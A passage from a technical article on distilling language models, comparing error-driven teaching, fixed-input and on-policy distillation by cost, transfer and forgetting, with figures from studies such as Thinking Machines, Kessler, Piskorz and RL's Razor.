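where $P$ is each student's probability of reaching the prefix. If the bad student reaches a prefix half the time and the good one would reach it in one answer out of 200, the good student's loss there counts for only 1% of its original value. The weight never goes above 1, because a prefix that is very rare in the recorded text could otherwise dominate the estimate.

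## What each approach costs in data, teacher queries and compute

The bounds in the previous section count only recorded answers or teacher queries. They leave out the compute needed to generate the student's outputs and run each round of training, as well as teacher answers that turn out to be useless.

### Choosing which questions the teacher imitates

Kessler and colleagues tested error-driven teaching on a fixed budget in a study published in December 2025. In each round, a selection rule picks 1,000 of the seed questions that the student has answered, and the teacher writes and answers a new question modelled on each. The student then restarts from its original weights and trains on all the new examples collected so far.

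The baseline picks the 1,000 questions at random without considering the student, so it is equivalent to generating the whole dataset in advance. The experiments used four reasoning tasks, each with a different student. The accuracies in the table come from the selection rule that did best overall.

| Task | Student | Seed questions | New examples | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
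| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Mistral-7B | 7,473 | 10,000 | 80.6% | 94.9% |
| Competition problems (MATH, three easiest levels) | Llama-3-8B | 3,504 | 10,000 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| True-or-false logic (ProntoQA) | Qwen1.5-7B | 2,880 | 8,000 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Game of 24 | Qwen2.5-7B | 2,217 | 6,000 | 85.0% | 22.6% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The student far outperformed its teacher, o3-mini, because the teacher worked backwards from a known solution and did not have to solve any new puzzles. For example, 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24 stays true if we replace 13 × 8 with 26 × 4, which gives a new puzzle and its answer. A program then checked the arithmetic.

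The best rule, which chose questions with the student's help, needed 25% to 50% fewer examples than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

The best rule overall picks the questions on which the student's loss on its own answer is highest. If the student gave every token it wrote a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave every token 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The rule also used among the fewest resources, since computing this loss requires neither an answer key nor a call to the teacher. Having the teacher grade the student's answers did slightly worse overall, and Lion's rule, which takes equal numbers of easy and hard questions, did little better than random selection.

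The ranking varied between tasks. On ProntoQA, a rule based on a separate reward model, which scores the quality of answers, worked slightly better than one based on the student's loss. On the Game of 24, the same reward-model rule did worse than random selection, apparently because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Picking questions that the student got wrong, as LLM2LLM does, worked about as well as the best rule on three tasks but did worse than random selection on GSM8K.

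The difficulty of a new question depends only loosely on the difficulty of its seed. A single hard seed often produced an easy question, but a set of 1,000 hard seeds reliably produced a harder set than random seeds did. The teacher's rewriting already adds a good deal of variety, which may explain why rules that also aimed for variety gained so little.

Kessler and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of tokens the teacher read and wrote, though only for GSM8K. The rules that use the teacher as a judge used far more tokens than the others, because the teacher has to process more than seven GSM8K candidates for every question selected. Those tokens would have been better used on more training examples.

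However, the loop uses more student compute to save teacher tokens. Over ten rounds, the student trains on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000 examples for each pass through the data. A student trained once on a static dataset could match it with 13,000 to 20,000 examples, if the 33–100% range applies. The loop therefore takes roughly three to four times as much student training, and the student must also answer all the seed questions again in every round. This is worthwhile when the teacher is an expensive commercial model and the student is small, but not when the teacher's answers are nearly free.

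Kessler and colleagues also compare their GSM8K student, trained on 10,000 examples, with one trained on OpenMathInstruct, a fixed dataset of 1.8 million examples. Both started from the same Mistral model, and the OpenMathInstruct student reached 80.2%, slightly less than theirs. Nearly all of this 180-fold difference in dataset size must come from something other than the selection rule, such as the quality of the answers, because static generation with their own teacher would have needed at most twice as many examples.

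### Recorded answers at scale

Developers often accept a less efficient dataset because they can reuse it. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning several smaller models on about 800,000 recorded examples. According to Thinking Machines, the Qwen2.5 students with 7 and 14 billion parameters solved 55.5% and 69.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, respectively.

Public datasets let many developers reuse the same teacher answers. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, with answers from QwQ-32B, and the model reached 60% on the same competition. Thinking Machines did not have to run a teacher for this stage.

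However, each further improvement takes many more answers. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Thinking Machines extended that trend to estimate that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts, five times as many as reaching 60%.

### Rebuilding the 9-to-30-fold saving

On-policy distillation offers another way to continue from the same point. Alibaba, the company that makes the Qwen models, compared it with reinforcement learning in its technical report on Qwen3. Thinking Machines quote the results:

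| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-input distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. The difference on AIME is only about two of the 30 problems, but the reduction in GPU hours is far too large to be noise. The 1,800 GPU hours for distillation exclude the compute needed to train a strong teacher. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, so someone starting without one would have to add that compute to distillation's total.

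Thinking Machines then tried to reproduce the result. They started from the student that had reached 60% by training on recorded answers and trained it on-policy. It reached 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The student wrote four answers to each prompt, so the teacher scored about 308,000 answers.

They measured the cost in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Teacher's FLOPs | Student's FLOPs |
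|---|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 recorded answers | 60% | $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Continuing to 2 million recorded answers | about 70% (extrapolated) | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation after the first 400,000 | 70% | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

If the recorded answers already exist, the teacher's cost of writing them does not count, and the saving is

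$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{21}}{8.4 \times 10^{19} + 8.2 \times 10^{19}} \approx 9.$$

If the developer has to generate the answers, it is

$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{21} + 1.5 \times 10^{21}}{8.4 \times 10^{19} + 8.2 \times 10^{19}} \approx 30.$$

Thinking Machines estimates the saving in GPU hours at about 18-fold when the recorded answers already exist, because GPUs score a finished answer much more efficiently than they write one. Ignoring the compute used for scoring gives nearly the same figure, since $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ divided by $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ is about 18.

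All these figures depend on an extrapolation, because nobody trained the student on two million answers. The ninefold saving would be about threefold if one million answers had been enough to reach 70%, and about twentyfold if four million had been needed.

The savings also leave out the compute for the first 400,000 answers, which both routes need. The compute figures in the second row are four times those in the first, so they appear to cover only the additional 1.6 million answers. Including the first stage in both routes reduces the saving to 3.4-fold with existing answers and 4.4-fold with new ones. These savings are still substantial, and they are better estimates for someone starting from a base model. Most of the compute on the on-policy route goes into the fixed-input training that precedes the on-policy stage.

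The teacher and student in the last row use nearly the same amount of computation. By a standard rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. A teacher with 32 billion parameters needs 64 billion operations to score a token. A student with 8 billion needs 16 billion to write the token and 48 billion to learn from it, which is also 64 billion. Dividing either total by 64 billion gives about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 4,000 per answer. Thinking Machines counted operations for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although it actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. With a teacher ten times larger, scoring would take up most of the computation. Song and Zheng also note that a larger teacher leaves less computation for training the student.

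### Learning a skill that reinforcement learning has already found

Thinking Machines also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The student reached the teacher's accuracy in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, because it needed fewer steps and also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

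Distillation needs less training than reinforcement learning partly because the teacher gives richer feedback, and partly because reinforcement learning had already discovered the strategy that the student learned. Producing the first good model this way still requires the original reinforcement learning, plus the distillation. The reduction in training applies to every later student, and to anyone who can use a teacher that someone else has trained.

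### One prompt, thousands of answers

The single-prompt experiment was a variation on this one. Thinking Machines kept the same teacher but trained the student on one randomly chosen problem, finding the limit of $\sqrt{x}\,(\sqrt[3]{x+1} - \sqrt[3]{x-1})$ as $x$ grows. Training on 5,120 answers to this problem was enough for the student to roughly match the teacher. This reduced the number of prompts needed but took more computation than training on many prompts.

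*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this works. The main student had 1.5 billion parameters, and its teacher was a model of the same size and family with further training. The student trained on either one prompt or about 17,000, with 64 answers per step in both cases, so the amount of writing and scoring was similar. The figures are average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

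| Training steps | Answers written | One prompt | 17,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 300 | 19,200 | 68.5% | 69.8% |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 68.4% | 72.1% |

After 300 steps, the student trained on one prompt had gained nearly 90% as much as the student trained on 17,000 prompts. It then stopped improving while the other continued, so additional prompts matter in a long training run.

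They explain this by the fact that the student learns from prefixes, and a single prompt leads to many of them. They grouped the prefixes from the full training run into 200 clusters, using the teacher's internal representation of each. Answers to a single prompt reached 71.5% of the clusters, and answers to 16 dissimilar prompts reached 98.9%. Over 300 steps, training on those 16 prompts also matched the accuracy of training on the full set. Sixteen similar prompts did much worse, so the variety of the prompts mattered more than their number.

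The prompts' difficulty hardly mattered. Problems the student never solved worked as well as problems it always solved, because the teacher's scores do not depend on whether the final answer is correct. Prompts from ordinary conversations, of which at most a few in a thousand concerned mathematics, worked almost as well as mathematics problems. If these results hold, choosing prompts from the student's errors would save much less in on-policy distillation than when the teacher writes the answers. But the teachers in these experiments were closely related to their students, and probably did little more than help them use abilities they already had. Teaching a student many unfamiliar facts would almost certainly take more than one prompt.

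The number of training steps limited how much the student learned, and adding prompts did not make it learn faster. Fu and colleagues measured the average gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities on the student's text. Between step 30 and step 300, the gap shrank by 78% to 84%, whether the student trained on 1, 4, 16 or all of the prompts. Later steps closed a smaller share of the remaining gap.

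Another experiment reduced generation by training a student only on 64 answers it had written before training began. The student still improved for about 200 steps before progress stopped. This suggests that a developer could reuse a student's early answers for some time before generating new ones.

With the same single prompt, on-policy distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as reinforcement learning over 1,000 steps, and it kept its lead when Fu and colleagues compared the two by the number of tokens written. Once the student solved the problem almost every time, its answers all received the same verdict, so reinforcement learning had no signal to learn from. The teacher's scores still showed where the student's text differed from what the teacher would write.

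### What production recipes combine

For several recent large models, developers used on-policy distillation to merge models rather than to shrink one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student then writes its own answers and learns from more than ten of these specialists, mainly the one relevant to each task. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The process still includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, but the teachers go through it instead of the student.

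Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, combines three kinds of training. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the model first trains on millions of recorded answers written by specialised versions of itself. Xiaomi then trains specialists with reinforcement learning, and the student learns from them on its own text. By default, the score for each token is

$$\log \frac{p_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)} + \alpha A,$$

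where $A$ depends on whether the whole answer succeeded and $\alpha$ is its weight. The student can thus learn from the teacher's view of each token and from the final result. On most benchmarks, *MOPD* (2026) reports, the student matched or exceeded the relevant specialist.

The two companies disagree about how much teacher feedback to use. DeepSeek found that scoring only the token the student wrote made training unstable, so it uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *MOPD* found that scoring a single token worked about as well as scoring the few most likely tokens, at least when the teachers came from the same original model as the student.

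Full-vocabulary feedback from ten large teachers takes considerable engineering. DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing all the logits would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stores the much shorter list of numbers that a teacher's last layer turns into logits. A list of 7,000 numbers at two bytes each, for example, would take 14 kilobytes per token, while the logits would take at least 200. The system recomputes the logits when the student needs them and sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one teacher's last layer has to be in a GPU's memory at a time.

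Smaller projects face a simpler version of the same problem. *MMVistaReason* (2026), a recipe for models that reason about images, uses four GPUs for the student and two more for each teacher during on-policy distillation. When it collects recorded answers, it reduces teacher compute by sending only the difficult questions to the larger teachers.

Fresh answers also slow training, which has to wait for the student to write them. The wait is longest for agents, which take many turns and use tools between them. Across 25 sources of training tasks for MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi found that the average duration of an attempt varied by a factor of 66. DeepSeek has to save every token as the student writes it, in case a machine fails or another job takes over the hardware. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would take more compute and bias the training data toward short answers, which are more likely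 to finish before an interruption.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this work by having the student write a single new turn from any point in a recorded task. In a 40-turn task, for example, the student can practise the last turn without first writing the other 39 and waiting for the tools to respond. The teacher scores the new turn as usual. The earlier turns still come from the recording, so this is a compromise between fixed-input and on-policy distillation. Xiaomi uses it partly because some of its teachers learned only from recorded demonstrations and may give poor feedback after a long series of student mistakes.

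The order of training has also changed. MiMo-V2.6 first goes through reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, then distillation adds skills that are hard to grade automatically, such as developing a long game.

These methods are now common. Fu and colleagues list Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models trained with a combination of on-policy distillation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the recipes that draw on several specialists. But on-policy feedback doesn't always bring a large gain. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports that a student solved 65.4% of a set of geometry problems with fine-tuning on recorded answers and 65.7% with on-policy distillation. Pistis combines distillation with reinforcement learning for its 9-billion-parameter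 models and uses only reinforcement learning for its 27-billion-parameter models.

### Paying for answers the teacher gets wrong

Error-driven teaching has also been used in production. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve the programming skills of a deployed 7-billion-parameter model. The training budget was fixed, so each new example had to replace an old one, a tradeoff that the number of training examples doesn't show.

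The model attempted 65 competitive-programming tasks nine times each. Another model labelled the skills behind the tasks it failed every time, and a third wrote 41,280 new problems that required those skills. Removing near-duplicates left 20,292, and an automatic judge approved 4,064 of these. About nine in ten of the generated problems were therefore discarded before the teacher tried to solve any.

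The teacher then made four attempts at each problem, but most failed to produce a usable program, leaving about three quarters of the problems without a solution. The approach carries this risk because problems modelled on a student's failures are likely to be hard for the teacher too.

Rajbahadur and colleagues found two avoidable causes. Some problems had sample tests that contradicted their instructions, so they had a model rewrite the tests. The teacher also wasted many tokens rechecking the problem's constraints, so they extracted these and put them at the start of its reasoning. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that the teacher always used all four attempts.

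| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Usable solutions | 3,412 | 9,697 |
| Problems with at least one | 1,044 | 2,699 |
| Teacher tokens per attempt | 20,498 | 14,683 |
| Teacher tokens per usable solution | about 98,000 | about 25,000 |

The same teacher became four times as efficient with the same method of choosing topics. That is a larger saving than Kessler and colleagues got from choosing questions well, though the two results use different measures. The token counts exclude the extra model calls for rewriting tests and extracting constraints. The standard for "usable" was also loose. A solution only had to be valid Python code, because running every program to check its answer would have taken too much compute.

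The new examples took fewer resources to produce. To test whether they were also better, the researchers trained students on 3,412 solutions from each version and tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that hadn't been used to choose the topics. The student trained on neither set of solutions solved 42.6% of the problems.

| How the examples entered the training data | Original solutions | Solutions after the changes |
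|---|---|---|
| Added to the existing data | 43.8% | 49.4% |
| In place of existing data | 47.2% | 48.8% |

The changes helped in both cases, but it is uncertain how much. Strangely, the original solutions helped more when they replaced other data than when they were added to it. Rajbahadur and colleagues tested each student 16 times but trained only one per condition, so some of these differences could come from chance variation between training runs. The sets also covered different problems, since the second included at least one solution to every problem that had any.

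On-policy distillation avoids this waste because the teacher only has to score the student's attempt. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports experiments in which students improved even when their teacher, which had received additional training, could not solve any of the training problems.

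## What the student carries over to new tasks, and what it forgets

A student can answer new questions well without answering them as its teacher would. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured the student's accuracy on new inputs from its training task separately from its agreement with the teacher. Agreement is the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same most likely answer.

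Two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other, so measured agreement has to be compared with a baseline. A teacher that is right on 95% of test images and an unrelated model that is right on 75% must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also checked how often each teacher agreed with a student that learned from a different teacher.

With a small digit classifier and enough images, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. Agreement was much lower for ResNet-56, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so an exact copy was possible, yet agreement stayed below 80% even with artificial images added. The extra images raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher it was becoming more like. When the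 teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. For an ensemble of five, the best agreement was 86%, and students of a different ensemble often agreed with this one nearly as much.

The main cause was that training did not find the matching solution. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000, although the teacher's weights would have given perfect agreement. When the student started from a blend of the teacher's weights and random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement with 37.5% of the blend from the teacher, but not with 25%. So training may fail to match the teacher even when the student can represent it exactly, as many of the theoretical guarantees require.

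Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same pattern in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On six mathematics tests, the rank correlation between agreement and student performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. By "performance" they appear to mean the improvement from distillation. Small students improved much more, so pooling students of different sizes could hide a positive relationship. The teacher's probabilities did matter, since adding strong random noise to its logits cut one student's mathematics score from 55.9% to 5.9%.

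### Style, facts and reasoning

A student may not copy everything from its teacher, so what it copies first matters. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

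Much of that was style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% afterwards, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of LLaMA's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Factual accuracy did not rise similarly. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

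| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions modelled on the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of these changes may be due to format, since the test counts only exact matches. Students trained on the broad data learned to write conversational answers, while the 6,000 targeted examples had answers of a few words, like the test's. Even so, students improved on what their training data covered and on little else. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a better base model or an enormous amount of imitation data.

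A student that Thinking Machines later trained on 400,000 recorded answers solved 60% of a set of competition problems, which a model can't do by copying a confident tone. Judging by the computation Thinking Machines reports, the student processed roughly 8 billion tokens, over 50 times as many as the largest run in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023). Its base model was also much stronger, and its recorded answers contained long reasoning, whereas most of the 2023 data was ordinary chat. The 2023 title was therefore too pessimistic about reasoning, but the paper's finding that a student improves mainly on what its data covers has held up better.

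The choice of questions therefore matters for transfer, and error-driven teaching is one way to choose them. Most of the error-driven experiments described earlier tested the student on the task that supplied its errors. Lion and the deployed programming model also improved on separate tests, but neither experiment separates the benefit of targeting the student's errors from that of more training on reasoning or code.

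### Varying one choice at a time

Fixed-input and on-policy students usually differ in other ways besides the source of their text. Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (the size of each training step) independently, which makes their study the best available test of what on-policy text contributes by itself.

They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with about 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three numbers to reach a target. They first trained a separate teacher for each task. Each student then trained for 150 steps, with 32 answers per step, using the teacher's full probabilities at every token. They ran every combination three times at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005.

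The best average accuracy over the three tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL averaged 71–73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. But on the medical questions alone, the on-policy student trained with forward KL got 67.0% at the lower learning rate and 55.7% at the higher one.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested each student on seven unrelated benchmarks before and after training, covering areas including general knowledge, instruction following, programming and social reasoning. They also counted the parameters that barely changed.

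| Learning rate | Change in benchmark average | Parameters that barely changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | At most 1.3 points | 85–90% |
| 0.00005 | Down 11.2 to 14.0 points | 52–60% |

Whether the training text came from the teacher or the student made little difference to either measure. Students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than on-policy students at nearly all of the six learning rates tested on Countdown. With forward KL, the lower learning rate avoided most of the forgetting and gave about the same accuracy on the new task, so the student did not have to forget that much to learn it.

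The pattern was similar for Qwen students with 1.5 billion parameters. It also held when Piskorz and colleagues estimated the KL from one sampled token at each position instead of from the whole vocabulary.

However, their students were small, and the answers in the main experiments averaged only about 94 to 135 tokens, while the case for on-policy training is strongest for long answers. In one test on mathematics problems, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, raising the score from 53.1% to as much as 59.0%. But they ran each combination only once in that test and picked each student's best score during training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The higher learning rate again caused far more forgetting than the choice of text.

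### Why reverse KL needs the student's own text

The gradients explain much of the difference between the two directions. With $p_v$ and $q_v$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities of token $v$, the gradients with respect to the student's logit $z_v$ are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_v} = q_v - p_v, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_v} = q_v\left(\log\frac{q_v}{p_v} - \text{reverse KL}\right).$$

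The forward gradient is large whenever the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token are far apart. The reverse gradient is multiplied by $q_v$, so it nearly disappears for a token the student almost never generates, even if the teacher gives that token a high probability. In the earlier example, "She went to work by", the teacher gives "train" a probability of 0.49 but the student puts nearly everything on "bus", so the reverse gradient for "train" is close to zero.

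| Student's probability for "train" | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.045 |
| 0.0001 | −0.49 | −0.0009 |

A teacher's recorded answer contains many tokens that an untrained student would rarely write. At those positions, forward KL pulls the student strongly toward the teacher's choice, while reverse KL hardly changes the student. When the student writes the text itself, it has usually given a fair probability to the tokens it wrote, so reverse KL can correct those probabilities.

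Reverse KL can also produce very large gradients. Suppose the student gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of $\delta$. For that token, the forward KL gradient is $0.5 - \delta$, which never exceeds 0.5. The reverse KL gradient is $\tfrac14\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, which is 1.1 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 3.5 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$, and grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.

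Piskorz and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much the source of the text can matter. Let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be two ways of writing the answers, such as the teacher and the student, and let $g(\rho)$ be the average update from forward KL on text from $\rho$. Then

$$\|g(\rho) - g(\rho')\| \le 2\sqrt{2}\,B\;\mathrm{TV}(\rho, \rho'),$$

where $B$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of answers. If we replace 1% of the answers, the average forward update can change by at most about $0.028B$. No such bound exists for reverse KL, because the replaced answers might contain a token to which the teacher gives a probability of almost zero.

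The bound limits how much the source of the text can affect a single update, but it doesn't prove that the student's text is the better source for reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues therefore tested this by generating text with blends of the teacher and student, from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. On Countdown, students trained with forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, and at the lower learning rate their accuracy varied by only 5.2 points. At that rate, students trained with reverse KL did well on student-like text and badly on teacher-like text. At the higher rate, reverse KL training was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

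Some of the instability may come from the set-up. In most of the experiments, the teacher's probabilities had a temperature of 0.5, which squares the ratio between any two of them. A token that was a thousand times less likely than another became a million times less likely, and reverse KL handles large ratios badly. The temperature at which the teacher writes its text matters too. On the medical questions, reverse KL on the teacher's text scored 5.7% at the lower learning rate, but 27.0% when the teacher wrote at a temperature of 1 with the same loss function. Piskorz and colleagues also limited the size of every update, and reverse KL did considerably worse without that limit.

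When students were trained with forward KL on their own text, much of that text became incoherent early in training on the science and medical questions. Both the teacher and the student then spread their probability for the next token over much of the vocabulary, so the KL was low even though neither model was producing anything useful. Training recovered from the beginning of the answer onwards, as better early tokens gave the teacher more coherent text to judge. The students still answered reasonably well at a temperature of 0.5, but their accuracy on the science questions fell sharply at a temperature of 1.

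### Harder problems and repeated attempts

On-policy text had its clearest advantage on problems harder than those in training. Piskorz and colleagues gave four-number puzzles to the students they had trained on three-number Countdown. At the lower learning rate, with both KL directions, accuracy rose steadily as the training text became more student-like, and it was 10–15% higher with on-policy text than with the teacher's. Better performance on the original puzzle cannot explain this, since the forward-KL students were about equally good at it whichever text they trained on.

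One possible reason is that a four-number puzzle leads the student into more dead ends, and only on-policy training had taught it how to continue from dead ends it had reached itself. The experiment does not test this explanation.

The KL direction mattered more for repeated attempts at the original puzzle. Among on-policy students with similar single-attempt accuracy, those trained with forward KL were clearly more likely than those trained with reverse KL to solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. This fits the loss of variety that other researchers found with reverse KL.

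Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, so a student's lead after distillation is useful only if it lasts through that training. Piskorz and colleagues trained 24 of the Countdown students on four-number puzzles for another 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions. Students that had used reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. The students that finished with the highest rewards had started near 0%. They had learned from the teacher's text, either with forward KL at the lower rate or with reverse KL at the higher one. Accuracy straight after distillation can therefore be a poor guide to which student to train further. The rewards were measured on training puzzles under one set of reinforcement-learning settings, so they do not establish that the teacher's text is the better preparation.

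### Whether on-policy training forgets less

The finding on forgetting seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. With either method, a model can learn more of the new skill if it forgets more of the old ones, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little loss of old ones, while fine-tuning lost far more at the same level of new skill, especially in mathematics. Because they compared the best results from many settings, a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

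Their explanation is that a task often has many correct solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. They tested this with a small network that had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "4", 0.15 to "8", 0.05 to "2" and 0.20 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer. The closest solution drops the odd digits and keeps the rest in proportion, which gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and its KL from the original is $\log(1/0.80) = 0.22$. Fine-tuning on labels that are always "2" leads to an equally correct solution, but its KL from the original is $\log(1/0.05) = 3.0$.

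Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In the digit experiment, a curve based on forward KL from the original network to the trained one explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

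Two further tests show that on-policy text is not essential to limit forgetting. A small network fine-tuned on the correct labels closest to its original outputs forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the second test, which used fixed-input distillation, a model was fine-tuned on answers from a teacher that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It had the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones as reinforcement learning, because the teacher had already found a solution close to the original model.

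This view resolves most of the conflict. In reinforcement learning, training on the model's own text affects which solution the model finds, whereas in distillation the teacher already determines the solution. Piskorz and colleagues trained their student models to match the same teacher whichever model wrote the text, so Shenfeld and colleagues' rule predicts similar forgetting, which is what Piskorz and colleagues found.

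The effect of the learning rate is harder to reconcile with the rule. Some students trained at different learning rates had nearly equal accuracy on the new task but differed by more than 10 points on the old benchmarks. The rule could still hold if the larger steps took the student's answers further from the original model's, but Piskorz and colleagues report changes in parameters, not this distance. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change on the new task damages old skills.

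### The company assistant

Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation to repair forgetting. They wanted an assistant that knew their internal documents and still followed instructions well. They started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on the documents, either alone or mixed with chat data. Qwen3-8B had generated the chat answers itself, and they were included to help preserve its earlier behaviour.

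| Stage | Questions about company documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| Same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mix of documents and chat kept instruction following at its original level. Neither did LoRA, a method that restricts how much the parameters can change, and the model also learned less from the documents with LoRA. The original Qwen3-8B then served as the teacher for the fine-tuned model, on ordinary chat prompts unrelated to the company. This restored most of the lost skill and raised knowledge of the documents by 5 points. The teacher knew less about the company than the student did, so this gain cannot have come from the teacher's knowledge. Perhaps the student became better at using what it had already learned.

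This is a practical way to add knowledge to a model whose training data is unavailable, because it requires only a copy of the model from before the new training. But the student's own text may not have been necessary, since Thinking Machines did not report a run in which the student learned from the old model's probabilities on recorded chat.

They do argue for on-policy text, based on a separate experiment in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to chat prompts. The model had nothing to learn from these answers, yet its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate they tried. They attribute this to each batch of answers differing slightly from the model's true probabilities, which makes the model drift and its earlier answers gradually become off-policy.

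The noise in hard labels is enough to start that drift, because it cancels out of the gradient only on average. With the original model's full probabilities as soft targets, the gradient would be zero at the start, even on recorded text. On-policy distillation has the same advantage, because a token's score is zero when teacher and student give it the same probability. A comparison with soft targets on fixed answers is therefore still needed, and the results of Piskorz and colleagues suggest that training on them would do well at a low learning rate.

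Other evidence suggests that the source of recorded text matters. Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-8B kept its skills better when the chat answers in its training data were its own than when they came from the larger Qwen3-32B. They cite similar results from *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025). This fits the account of Shenfeld and colleagues, since a model's own answers lie closer to its original behaviour than another model's do.

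### Traits nobody meant to teach

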